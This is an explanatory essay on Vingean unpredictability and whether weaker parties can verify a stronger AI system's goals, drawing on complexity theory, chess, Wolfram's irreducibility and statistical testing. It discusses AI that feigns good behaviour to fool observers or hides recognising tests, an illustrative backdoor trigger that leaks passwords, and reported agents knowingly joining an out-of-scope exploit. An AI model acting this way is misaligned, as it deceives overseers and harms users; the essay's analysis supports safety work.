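# Vingean unpredictability and whether weaker agents can verify stronger agents' goals

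## Predicting an agent and checking an agent

Vingean unpredictability is the difficulty of predicting an agent's actions because the agent is more capable than the predictor, rather than because it acts randomly. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about the idea because they expect companies to build systems more capable than any human, and some of them conclude that humans will then be unable to check such a system's goals. However, complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much time and memory problems require, has models in which a weak party can check certain claims made by a far stronger party that it does not trust and cannot predict. Most of the disagreement is over whether claims about a system's goals can be checked this way, which is an open question.

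Suppose a company has trained a system that now writes software better than any of the company's engineers. Its programs pass their tests, and the customers are happy. Before the managers let the system run on the company's own servers, they want to know what its goal is. The goal may be to write working software. Or the system may have some other goal, and be writing working software for now because good work will get it onto the servers.

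Parts of this case already exist. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported roughly 4,000 attempted problems and 372 families of related results. Mathematicians can check whether one of these proofs holds, but the model's goals are a separate matter. Other parts of the case are still missing, at least for some models on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judged the model "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

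Developers already have to make claims about their models' aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated it "very unlikely" that the company's models had unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that show up across many situations). The company based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned on purpose, a review of its training processes, and its assessment of the finished models. According to a commentary on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, much of this case depends on the assumption that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. Given that assumption, the company can treat not having seen misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. This is ordinary inductive reasoning and may well be right, but it gets weaker as the model gets better at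 hiding things. The report lists among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Four questions about one system

The managers' wish to understand the system covers four different questions:

1. What will the system do next? Given this bug report, which lines of code will it change?
2. What outcome will it produce? Will the program work when the customer runs it?
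3. Is a given output correct? Does the sorting routine it has just written sort every list?
4. What is its goal? What is it trying to bring about, including in situations the company has never put it in?

The engineers cannot predict which lines it will change. If they could, they could write the same code themselves. They may still be confident that the program will work, much as Deep Blue's programmers expected the chess computer to win without foreseeing its moves. An output is correct if it meets its specification, regardless of who produced it, so a sorting routine that sorts every list is correct even if a saboteur wrote it.

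A goal property is a statement about what a system is trying to bring about, as opposed to what it did on a given input. Testing may not reveal a goal property, because two systems with different goals can behave identically for as long as anyone tests them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, makes this point in an essay on why it expects alignment, giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, to fail in practice. MIRI writes that a system with other aims could behave well in order to fool its observers. Such a system could even mislead them about how capable it is.

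### A known list of numbers

None of this is due to secrecy, since the company owns every part of the system. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, that uses a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers choose a way to score its outputs, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the system and look at every intermediate result.

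Nobody wrote the system's purpose into that file, whereas Deep Blue's programmers wrote down the criterion by which it chose its moves. The engineers in the example did write down a score, but the score was a test that the system's behaviour had to pass during training. MIRI argues that training a system hard on a score does not by itself make the score its goal. Its one full example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet the humans it produced invented contraception. The comparison may not carry over well to neural networks, but it is enough to show that an engineer cannot infer the system's goal from the training recipe without further argument.

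Engineers might instead try to check an agent's goals by examining the numbers inside it. MIRI describes a network as "giant inscrutable matrices" and complains that no general method exists for putting a particular inner property into a system or verifying that it is there. Researchers have since made some progress in interpreting a network's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a particular input (the weights stay the same across inputs). They trained one copy of the model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit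 of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

The managers would like to have that kind of fact, and it came from inside the model. But the training rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means. A description of one activation is also far from a description of the system's overall goals.

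Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of networks, no longer aims to understand them completely. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because it worries that models increasingly think without putting their thoughts into words, so that reading their outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. The company in the example is in much the same position, with a complete description of the arithmetic its system performs but only a patchy description of the system as an agent with aims.

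### Three ways of being weaker

The engineers are weaker than their system, and "weaker" can mean at least three things here.

An agent can be weaker because it has less compute, meaning it can carry out fewer steps of calculation in the time available. A person with pen and paper could in principle work through the same steps as a chess program, but finishing a game would take longer than a lifetime.

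Being weaker can mean having less knowledge. MIRI's illustration is an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design, that person could not work out why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody then knew. More time to study the design would not help much.

It can also mean being less skilled at search. Suppose two people with the same vocabulary spend half an hour on the same crossword. One finishes and the other gets stuck, because the first has a better sense of which guesses are worth trying. This is at least part of what MIRI means when it writes that a powerful AI will look through options that humans never consider.

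Compute, search ability and knowledge of the world often go together, but they need not. Enough compute can make up for poor search, since an inefficient searcher with unlimited time can try everything, but it cannot make up for missing facts about the world. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the weaker agents only as "less intelligent", and a reader objected in a comment that a chess program's advantage over people might come from speed alone. Complexity theory mostly studies parties who differ in compute, where the weak party understands the question but lacks the time to work out the answer.

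### Problems, certificates and provers

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. For example, checking a wedding list for repeated names by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 guests and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the list makes the work about four times as long. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

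Suppose some of the guests have quarrelled, and the hosts want to know whether they can seat everyone at three large tables with no two enemies at the same one. There are 3 to the power of 100 ways to distribute 100 guests, a number with 48 digits, and nobody knows a method that always settles the question quickly. But if the answer is yes, a valid seating plan proves it, and the hosts can check the plan against the list of quarrels in minutes. The plan is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a claim quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time method can check.

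coNP is the mirror image, the class of questions for which every *no* answer has such a certificate. Is it impossible to get a free drink out of a certain vending machine, whatever twenty buttons a customer presses? If the answer is no, twenty presses that release a can are the certificate, and anyone can try them. A yes answer is a statement about every possible sequence, and with ten buttons there are a hundred billion billion of those. Sometimes there is a neat argument that covers them all at once. For coNP questions in general, nobody knows of a short certificate for yes.

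PSPACE is the class of questions that a method can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. The limit again grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. The standard example is deciding who wins a game if both sides play perfectly. A game of forty moves with ten options at each move can go in 10 to the power of 40 ways, but an analyst with enough time can check them all using only a small notebook. The analyst follows one line of play to the end, notes who won, erases the last move, tries the next one, and so on back to the start. Reusing the notebook this way also works for seating plans and button presses, so PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. It seems to contain harder questions too, because a certificate that the first player can force a win would apparently have to include an answer to everything the opponent might try, which would usually make it far too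 long to read.

In complexity theory, the prover is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim, and the verifier is the weaker, trusted party that decides whether to accept it. In the simplest arrangement, the prover provides a certificate and the verifier checks it. In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks the prover questions, usually chosen partly at random.

A taste test can check an ability that the tester lacks. Suppose someone claims to be able to tell two brands of cola apart, and the tester cannot. The tester tosses a coin out of the taster's sight to decide which brand to pour, and the taster names it. A taster who can tell the brands apart is right every time. Someone who is guessing has an even chance in each round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

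Two guarantees make such a test worth running. Soundness means that the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, however the prover tries to cheat. Completeness means that a willing and able prover can get a true claim accepted. Only completeness depends on the prover's cooperation. A taster who can tell the drinks apart may still refuse to take part or give wrong answers on purpose, and the tester will then reject a true claim.

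Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply these roles to AI, with the model as the prover and a human as the verifier. Their example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Having a person read every passage would take too much work just to produce one piece of training feedback, so they look for procedures in which the person judges only a few passages and the guarantees still hold. The claim being checked in this example, that the contract is correct, is about an output.

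### The argument

The case for pessimism about checking goals can be put in three lines:

1. Weaker agents cannot predict stronger ones.
2. Verifying an agent's goals requires predicting the agent.
3. So weaker agents cannot verify the goals of stronger agents.

Premise (1) states Vinge's Principle without the qualifications in Arbital's wording. Arbital limits the principle to exact moves in domains too complicated for perfect play, and says that people who write a chess program lose the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". The reasoning is that anyone who could predict each move of a better player could make those moves and play just as well.

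Premise (2) connects a claim about actions to a claim about aims, and people assume it more often than they defend it. It is plausible because aiming at working software implies, among other things, that the system will keep writing working software even when it could gain something by doing otherwise. It is hard to see how the managers could be sure of that without knowing what the system would do in that situation. The conclusion (3) follows from the two premises, provided that "weaker" and "predict" mean the same thing in both.

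MIRI's essay contains much of the material for this argument but does not state it in this form. MIRI argues that people cannot mentally check all the possibilities a smarter system examines, cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good, and cannot rely on watching behaviour to learn what a system may want to hide. The first two claims concern actions, outputs and outcomes, and only the third concerns goals. MIRI also says explicitly that it is not claiming impossibility in principle. It expects that ordinary human science could solve these problems with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But if the three-line argument is right, no amount of time or ingenuity would let the managers verify their system's goals while it remains the stronger party.

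## Vingean unpredictability and when it holds

Vinge came across the problem while trying to write fiction. In 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee that got the device first. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the story he considered important, the one with a human hero. The editor John W. Campbell bought "Bookworm, Run!" for the magazine *Analog*.

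Vinge never wrote what he called the "important" story, about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes his account of trying something similar, which Campbell rejected in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who writes a superhuman character has to come up with superhuman thoughts. Vinge advised other writers to keep such characters offstage, or to show them while they are children, disguised or senile.

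Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rephrased the lesson as Vinge's Law: characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. Authors can cheat a little by planting a useful tool in an early chapter or deciding that a clever-sounding plan will work. They can also spend months on a puzzle that the hero solves in seconds, which is why the novelist Larry Niven found very fast minds easier to write than very deep ones. Someone trying to predict a real chess program has none of these advantages.

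The nonfiction version is Vinge's Principle, which holds that a less capable agent cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions in domains too complex for perfect play. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* adds that this is true even if the weaker agent knows the stronger agent's goals.

The principle is much weaker than Vinge's own view. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he predicted that events after superhuman intelligence arrives would be "fundamentally unintelligible" to people. He said that Mark Twain could catch up with the twenty-first century in a day or two, but that nobody could explain the modern world to a goldfish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed, predicting, for example, that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that the laws of physics would let people exclude some possibilities.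 Both objections count against Vinge's broad claim but not against the principle, since neither involves predicting an exact action. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* likewise rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

### Copying a better player

Suppose Anna, a club chess player, could predict Deep Blue's move in any position. By copying those moves, she would play exactly as well as Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But a club player doesn't play that well, so Anna cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

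This argument rules out only a perfect record of predictions. Many chess moves are easy to guess, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece. Suppose Anna correctly predicts nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves. Over a forty-move game, she would still choose a different move about four times, and one bad choice can lose a game against Kasparov. So Anna could predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still be a far weaker player.

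Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the argument from chess to superintelligence in general. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
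2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof refutes only the supposition in (1), and only if "accurately" means getting every decision right. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, granting that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

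Going from (1) to (2) takes for granted that the prediction arrives in time, which a pen-and-paper calculation of Deep Blue's moves would not.

The step from (2) to (3) fails if the person has help. A player who barely knows the rules can make all of Deep Blue's moves by hearing them through an earpiece connected to a second copy of Deep Blue, but few people would call that player as good at chess as Deep Blue. So the proof covers only unaided prediction, the same limit stated on Arbital. A roboticist friend of Vinge's raised a related objection, that the future would not be unintelligible to people whose own intelligence was increasing along with the machines'.

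There is also a problem with (4). "Smarter than any person" compares overall ability, while a prediction concerns a particular task. A person could match a superintelligence at one task and still be far behind it in general. There is a contradiction only if the superintelligence is better at that task.

Yampolskiy then concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof alone, which shows that some of the system's decisions will surprise people. A surprising decision can be harmless, so the conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can put a limit on how much harm the unforeseen actions might do.

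### Rich domains

A superintelligence has no advantage at tic-tac-toe over a ten-year-old who knows the basic strategy, because the child can always force a draw. The child still may not know where the superintelligence will move. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play well, so a perfect player could start on any of them. But this uncertainty is not Vingean, because it comes from several moves being equally good and would be just as great against another ten-year-old. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and explain it completely.

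A domain is rich if it is too complicated for a given agent to master in this way. According to AISafety.info, this happens when either the possible strategies are too numerous or irregular for the agent to find the best ones, or the agent's knowledge of how the domain works does not let it set absolute limits on what can happen there. Richness therefore depends on the agent. For example, tic-tac-toe is rich for a four-year-old.

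Writers disagree about whether chess is a rich domain. The entry *rich domain* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, requires both conditions. Chess as a mathematical game has far too many lines of play for anyone to search, but its rules strictly limit what can happen on the board. AISafety.info counts chess as rich, whereas Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, counts only chess in the real world as rich. The disagreement doesn't affect Vinge's Principle, because the copying argument depends only on the weaker player being unable to find the best moves.

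Guarantees about a machine's behavior depend on what the machine can affect. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real chess game that have little to do with chess, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and switching pieces while the opponent looks away. Someone who is sure that a program will stick to legal moves is assuming that it can't affect anything else. That assumption is reasonable for Deep Blue but less reasonable for a system that writes software and runs on a company's servers.

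At the other extreme, some domains are so chaotic that extra intelligence hardly helps. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as its example. After more than a few bounces, the ball's path depends on differences too small for anyone to measure, so neither a person nor any possible machine can plan the next shot in advance. A machine might still score higher by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. But a gap in ability does not explain why the ball is unpredictable, since it is unpredictable to people and machines alike. Vinge's Principle applies to domains between these extremes, where the weaker agent cannot play perfectly and a stronger agent can still do better.

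### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In chess, an observer can be unsure of a strong player's next move yet confident that the player will win. This is called Vingean uncertainty, and a thought experiment from Arbital shows how it differs from ordinary uncertainty about a random process.

Suppose Ben, an average chess player, is playing against Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, he writes down a probability for every legal move. His probabilities can be well calibrated even if he understands very little, meaning that moves he rates at 5% are played about 5% of the time. With twenty legal moves, for example, he could give each one 5%. Now suppose a second machine, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using Ben's probabilities. If Ben gives a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

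In any position, Ben has the same expectations about either machine's next move. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and, if he is a decent player, to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that on each turn Ben assigns a total probability of 2% to moves that look to him like blunders. Over forty turns, the chance that RandomBlue plays at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Most of these moves will be as bad as they look, so Ben is pleased to see one. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, he should worry. Deep Blue plays the move that its search rates highest, so the sacrifice must have scored above every alternative. Ben may have overrated the move he expected, but the sacrifice beat all the others too, which suggests that it is much stronger than it looks. For Deep Blue, Ben's 2% is therefore mostly the chance that he has misjudged the position.

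Ben can hold these two expectations only because he is not logically omniscient. A logically omniscient reasoner knows everything that follows from what they already know. Take Ben's own replies as settled, and call the machine's moves m1, m2 and so on. The probability of a whole game is then the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second move given the first, and so on to the end:

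P(m1, m2, …, mn) = P(m1) × P(m2 | m1) × … × P(mn | m1, …, mn−1)

If two machines are equally likely to make each move, given everything played so far, they are equally likely to produce each complete game. Since the complete game determines who won, a logically omniscient reasoner who expected the same moves from both machines would have to expect the same results. If this reasoner also knew Deep Blue's program, they would assign 100% probability to a single move each turn, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

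Ben cannot do this calculation because there are far too many possible games, and he often cannot tell from a position who is winning. He believes Deep Blue will win for other reasons, such as its past results and the fact that its programmers built it to look for winning moves.

### Surer of the result, less sure of the move

Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

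E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For equal players, d is 0 and E is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, or 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 is not quite a 91% chance of winning, since 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred games would also produce it. But the result clearly becomes more certain as the gap grows, while the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to foresee.

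The difficulty of predicting a stronger agent's moves probably levels off as the gap in intelligence grows. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that an observer's surprise is proportional to that gap, but Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* contains an apparent counterexample. Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so for both he can only guess the move that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win. For an observer this weak, an even stronger player would make the result more certain without changing the guesses about moves.

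If the gap in skill is small, the result is uncertain too. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. That is 58% of the points, which corresponds to an Elo gap of just under 60, though six games are too few for a reliable estimate. Two players this close cannot foresee all of each other's moves, and neither can be confident of winning the next game.

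Ratings predict results only when both players are trying to win. If someone has paid a grandmaster to lose, the 800-point gap does not predict the result. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive, provided the visitor knows that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Without knowing what the friend wants, the visitor could not predict the arrival. The managers in the earlier software example cannot start from the equivalent knowledge, because they are still trying to find out what their system's goal is.

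Even a correct forecast of the result leaves a lot out. The visitor may arrive on time, as predicted, and find that the friend broke the speed limit all the way. Similarly, AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* says that people might rightly predict that an advanced AI will achieve its goal and still be unable to predict the side effects.

### Surprises from less capable agents

An agent can also be unpredictable without being more capable than the people watching it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Uncontainability depends on the domain. Within the game, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that it will not knock the board over.

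Greater ability is the classic cause of uncontainability. An agent may also be uncontainable because it searches among options that people find hard to search, even if it is less competent than they are overall. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* mentions an old case of an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best. The algorithm was searching for a clock circuit and found an arrangement of transistors that worked as a radio. It didn't understand electronics, and any engineer would have been better at circuit design in general. But engineers usually think of the parts of a circuit as affecting one another through the wires, so they would be unlikely to look for such a solution.

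The copying argument cannot explain this case. If an engineer could predict all the algorithm's designs, the engineer would be at least as good a designer as the algorithm. Nobody doubted that, so the argument reaches no contradiction and does not prove that the engineer must fail to predict the designs. People failed to predict them because they were looking at other designs.

Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which the agent relies on facts that people do not know. People would then fail to recognise its plan as a good one even after seeing it, as with the air conditioner in MIRI's example. In chess, by contrast, a weaker player who has lost can often see why the winning moves worked.

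The managers therefore can't assume that a less capable system is more predictable. It could write worse software than their engineers and still use methods none of them would have thought of.

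## Running a model compared with predicting it

A person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program on paper. A reader who commented on Arbital's entry concluded from this that Vinge's Principle applies to such programs only when there is a time limit.

The time limit would matter a great deal to a person working out Deep Blue's moves by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one minute per position the person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. But a person running another Deep Blue would have each move as soon as the first machine did.

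The same is true in principle of a neural network, since a copy with the same weights gives the same output on any chosen input. In practice, language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the copy has to use the same random numbers. Engineers also have to make sure that small rounding differences between machines don't change a word.

The managers in the software example own the weights and the servers, so they have as much compute as their system. They can give a bug report to a copy on an isolated machine and see which lines it changes before they let the original work on a customer's program. A regulator without the weights can't do this. It could ask the company what the copy did, but would then need to trust the company or have some way to check a long computation without rerunning it.

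So Vinge's Principle should be read more narrowly. Arbital's wording already excludes machine aid, and people certainly can't work out Deep Blue's moves in their heads. But managers with a data center have little reason to care about the limits of unaided prediction. They would care about a different version, that nobody can predict a stronger agent with less computation than it takes to run it, because they want to know what the agent would do in many more situations than they have the computing power to run.

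The copying argument doesn't establish this version. If Anna, the club player, found a way to predict Deep Blue's moves with little computation, she would have a chess program that played as well as Deep Blue and needed little computation. This is logically possible, and programmers often find ways to get the same result with less computation. Suppose a program looks four moves ahead for each side, with 35 legal moves at every turn. It has to examine 35^8 final positions, or about 2.25 trillion. A standard technique, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. It selects the same move, as long as both programs break ties the same way, and in the best case it examines only about three million positions. Someone using it could then predict the slower program's move with about a millionth of the computation.

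### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes have an obvious shortcut, so we can predict the result without running every step. A clock that shows twelve o'clock now will show four o'clock in a million hours, because dividing a million by twelve leaves a remainder of four.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to predict its behaviour is to go through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself does. His examples are cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that all change colour at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Two of his automata produce repeating patterns, and a simple formula gives their state after any number of steps. A third produces a pattern with no visible regularity to exploit. Wolfram writes only that it "appears" to be irreducible, and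 he is right to be cautious, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that there isn't one.

MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* points out that a faster computer doesn't count as a shortcut, because it takes the same steps in less time. But someone with a machine that runs ten times as fast as an irreducible system could still learn in six minutes what that system will do over the next hour.

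An irreducible system is hard to predict even for someone who knows its rule and its exact starting state, whereas a pinball's path is hard to predict because it depends on differences too small to measure. Unlike Vingean unpredictability, this difficulty doesn't depend on how clever the predictor is. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that neither people nor AI systems can expect to find the outcome of an irreducible process without working through its steps. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If he is right, even a superintelligence would have to run the automaton to find out what it does.

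Irreducible systems can still have features that are easy to predict. MathWorld cites a 2004 result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who treated blocks of cells in an automaton as single cells. For some irreducible automata, the blocks followed a simpler rule whose results can be predicted without running every step. One was rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

### What mathematicians have proved

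Complexity theorists have proved that some problems have no fast solution. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. Let TIME(f(n)) be the set of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in at most a constant multiple of f(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. In its modern form, the theorem is that

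TIME(g(n)) is strictly smaller than TIME(f(n)) whenever g(n) × log g(n) / f(n) → 0

for any f that a program can itself compute within the time limit. For example, there are questions that a program can answer in about n³ steps but that no program can answer in about n² steps.

The proof constructs a program, D, that takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on that same text for a limited number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. If a much faster program, P, always gave the same answers as D, it would finish within the limit when D ran it on P's text. D would then give the opposite of P's answer, so P can't be a correct substitute for D. (If the text of P is so short that D runs out of steps, adding blank lines to it fixes this.) The logarithm covers the extra work D does to keep track of the program it is running.

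The theorem guarantees that some computations have no much faster substitute, but anyone who claims that Deep Blue or a particular neural network is one of them has to show it separately. D is a contrived program, built to differ on some question from every much faster program. The theorem also concerns questions of unlimited length, whereas many networks accept inputs only up to a fixed size. And a network might do far more computation than its answers require. If a network with a trillion weights answers "yes" to every question, anyone can predict it without doing any arithmetic.

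### Wolfram's argument about AI

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI system will "never do anything bad" if the behaviour of the system or its environment is irreducible. Engineers could rule out surprises only by making the system reducible, and it would then lose the full power of computation.

The same essay accepts that some features of an irreducible system are predictable, so the argument also needs the premise that "never does anything bad" is not one of them. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (Wolfram, 2026) describes a case where the feature people want is predictable. A cellular automaton is supposed to turn a row of n coloured cells into a row of 2n. It produces an irregular pattern along the way, and the number of steps it takes to settle varies seemingly at random with n. But the pattern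 is surrounded by a boundary that can only stay where it is or move inward, so Wolfram can show that the automaton always settles on the right answer, for every n.

It is also unclear how irreducible neural networks are. In the 2023 essay, Wolfram wrote that a single pass through a network is too shallow to be irreducible, because the data doesn't loop back. ChatGPT does feed its own text back in as it writes. He suspected that this might let it carry out any computation in a formal sense, but thought that in practice it was almost always doing something shallow. He was judging a chatbot from early 2023, and later models that write out pages of reasoning before they answer feed back much more text. By 2026, Wolfram was describing machine learning as putting together "lumps of irreducible computation". He compared trained networks to trained wild animals, whose behaviour nobody can be entirely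 sure of.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed these questions in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), which had two segments on irreducibility. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because its goals may diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI systems would develop the kind of goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. According to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram also said he had long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too.

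If the universe counts as smart, the weather presumably does too. But the weather doesn't change its behavior to fool forecasters, and Yudkowsky is worried about systems that might try to fool people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion* suggested, without being sure, that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are irreducible. This seems right, because a shortcut for computing their system's outputs would let the managers test it with less computation but wouldn't remove any harmful goals it had.

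The post also describes the two coming closer to agreement on one point. Wolfram suggested that small accidental quirks in a machine-learning system could later cause unwanted behaviour, and the post treats this as a real problem. Testers would like to find such quirks before the system goes into use.

### A million tests without a failure

Engineers can run their system on any input they choose, but not on all of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible hundred-word prompts. They therefore test a sample and assume that the system will behave similarly on the rest.

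Wolfram gives examples where this assumption fails, using very small Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One machine seems to add 1 to any number. It gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 6, but turns 7 into 9. Another is right up to 14 but turns 15 into 20, and a slightly larger one is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

In binary, 7 is 111, 15 is 1111 and 63 is 111111. To add 1 to such a number, a machine has to carry a 1 through every digit, and the machine that fails at 7 then writes some wrong digits on its way back. A tester who had studied how the machine works might have tried 7 first. Someone testing numbers at random would need luck to find a rare failure in a larger machine.

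Random tests still provide useful statistical evidence. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers draw N independent tests from the same mix of inputs that customers will provide. The probability that they see no failures is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If N is a million and p is 3 in a million, the chance of a clean run, with no failures, is e^(−3), or about 5%. With a higher failure rate, a clean run would be less likely. So after a million tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million.

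That would be an excellent result for many products, but over a billion uses, a rate of 3 in a million means about 3,000 failures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a similar point, that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when a system is widely used. Whether 3,000 failures are acceptable depends on their kind. A company could tolerate 3,000 misspelled comments in its customers' code, but probably not 3,000 deleted databases. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the testers would need about three billion clean tests.

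The calculation can also be correct and still miss the danger. Suppose a saboteur has hidden a rule in the system. Every input includes a 64-bit serial number, and if that number has one particular value, the system sends the customer's passwords to an outside address. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. The probability that a million random tests include the right one is

10^6 / (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 5 × 10^(−14)

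or about 5 in a hundred trillion. Even at a billion values per second, trying them all would take almost 600 years. The testers' limit of 3 in a million would hold for ordinary customers, who would almost never enter the right value by accident. It would give no protection against the saboteur, who knows the value and can enter it at any time.

Großmann reports a more general result by Agarwal (2026), that a finite number of observations is not enough, in general, to certify how a system will behave over an unlimited range of inputs. The managers would need some kind of proof for a guarantee about all inputs.

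### Tomorrow's inputs and the world's replies

The testers also have to assume that future inputs will be like the ones they tested, but next year a customer may send a bug report about a program that nobody has written yet. The company can wait for the report, run a copy of the system on it, and hold back the output until an engineer has reviewed it. This is a real safeguard, but reviewing a million outputs at five minutes each would take one engineer more than 40 years of full-time work.

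Future inputs may differ most from the tests in the situations that matter most. MIRI's essay points out that developers can't train a system by letting it take lethal actions and then penalising it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. The essay adds that greater intelligence gives a system new options, so some problems may not appear until it is more capable.

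Other agents can also create situations that testers didn't think of. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents recognised that people had not intended the attack but took part anyway. One wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A tester who ran each agent alone on a solvable task would not have created this situation.

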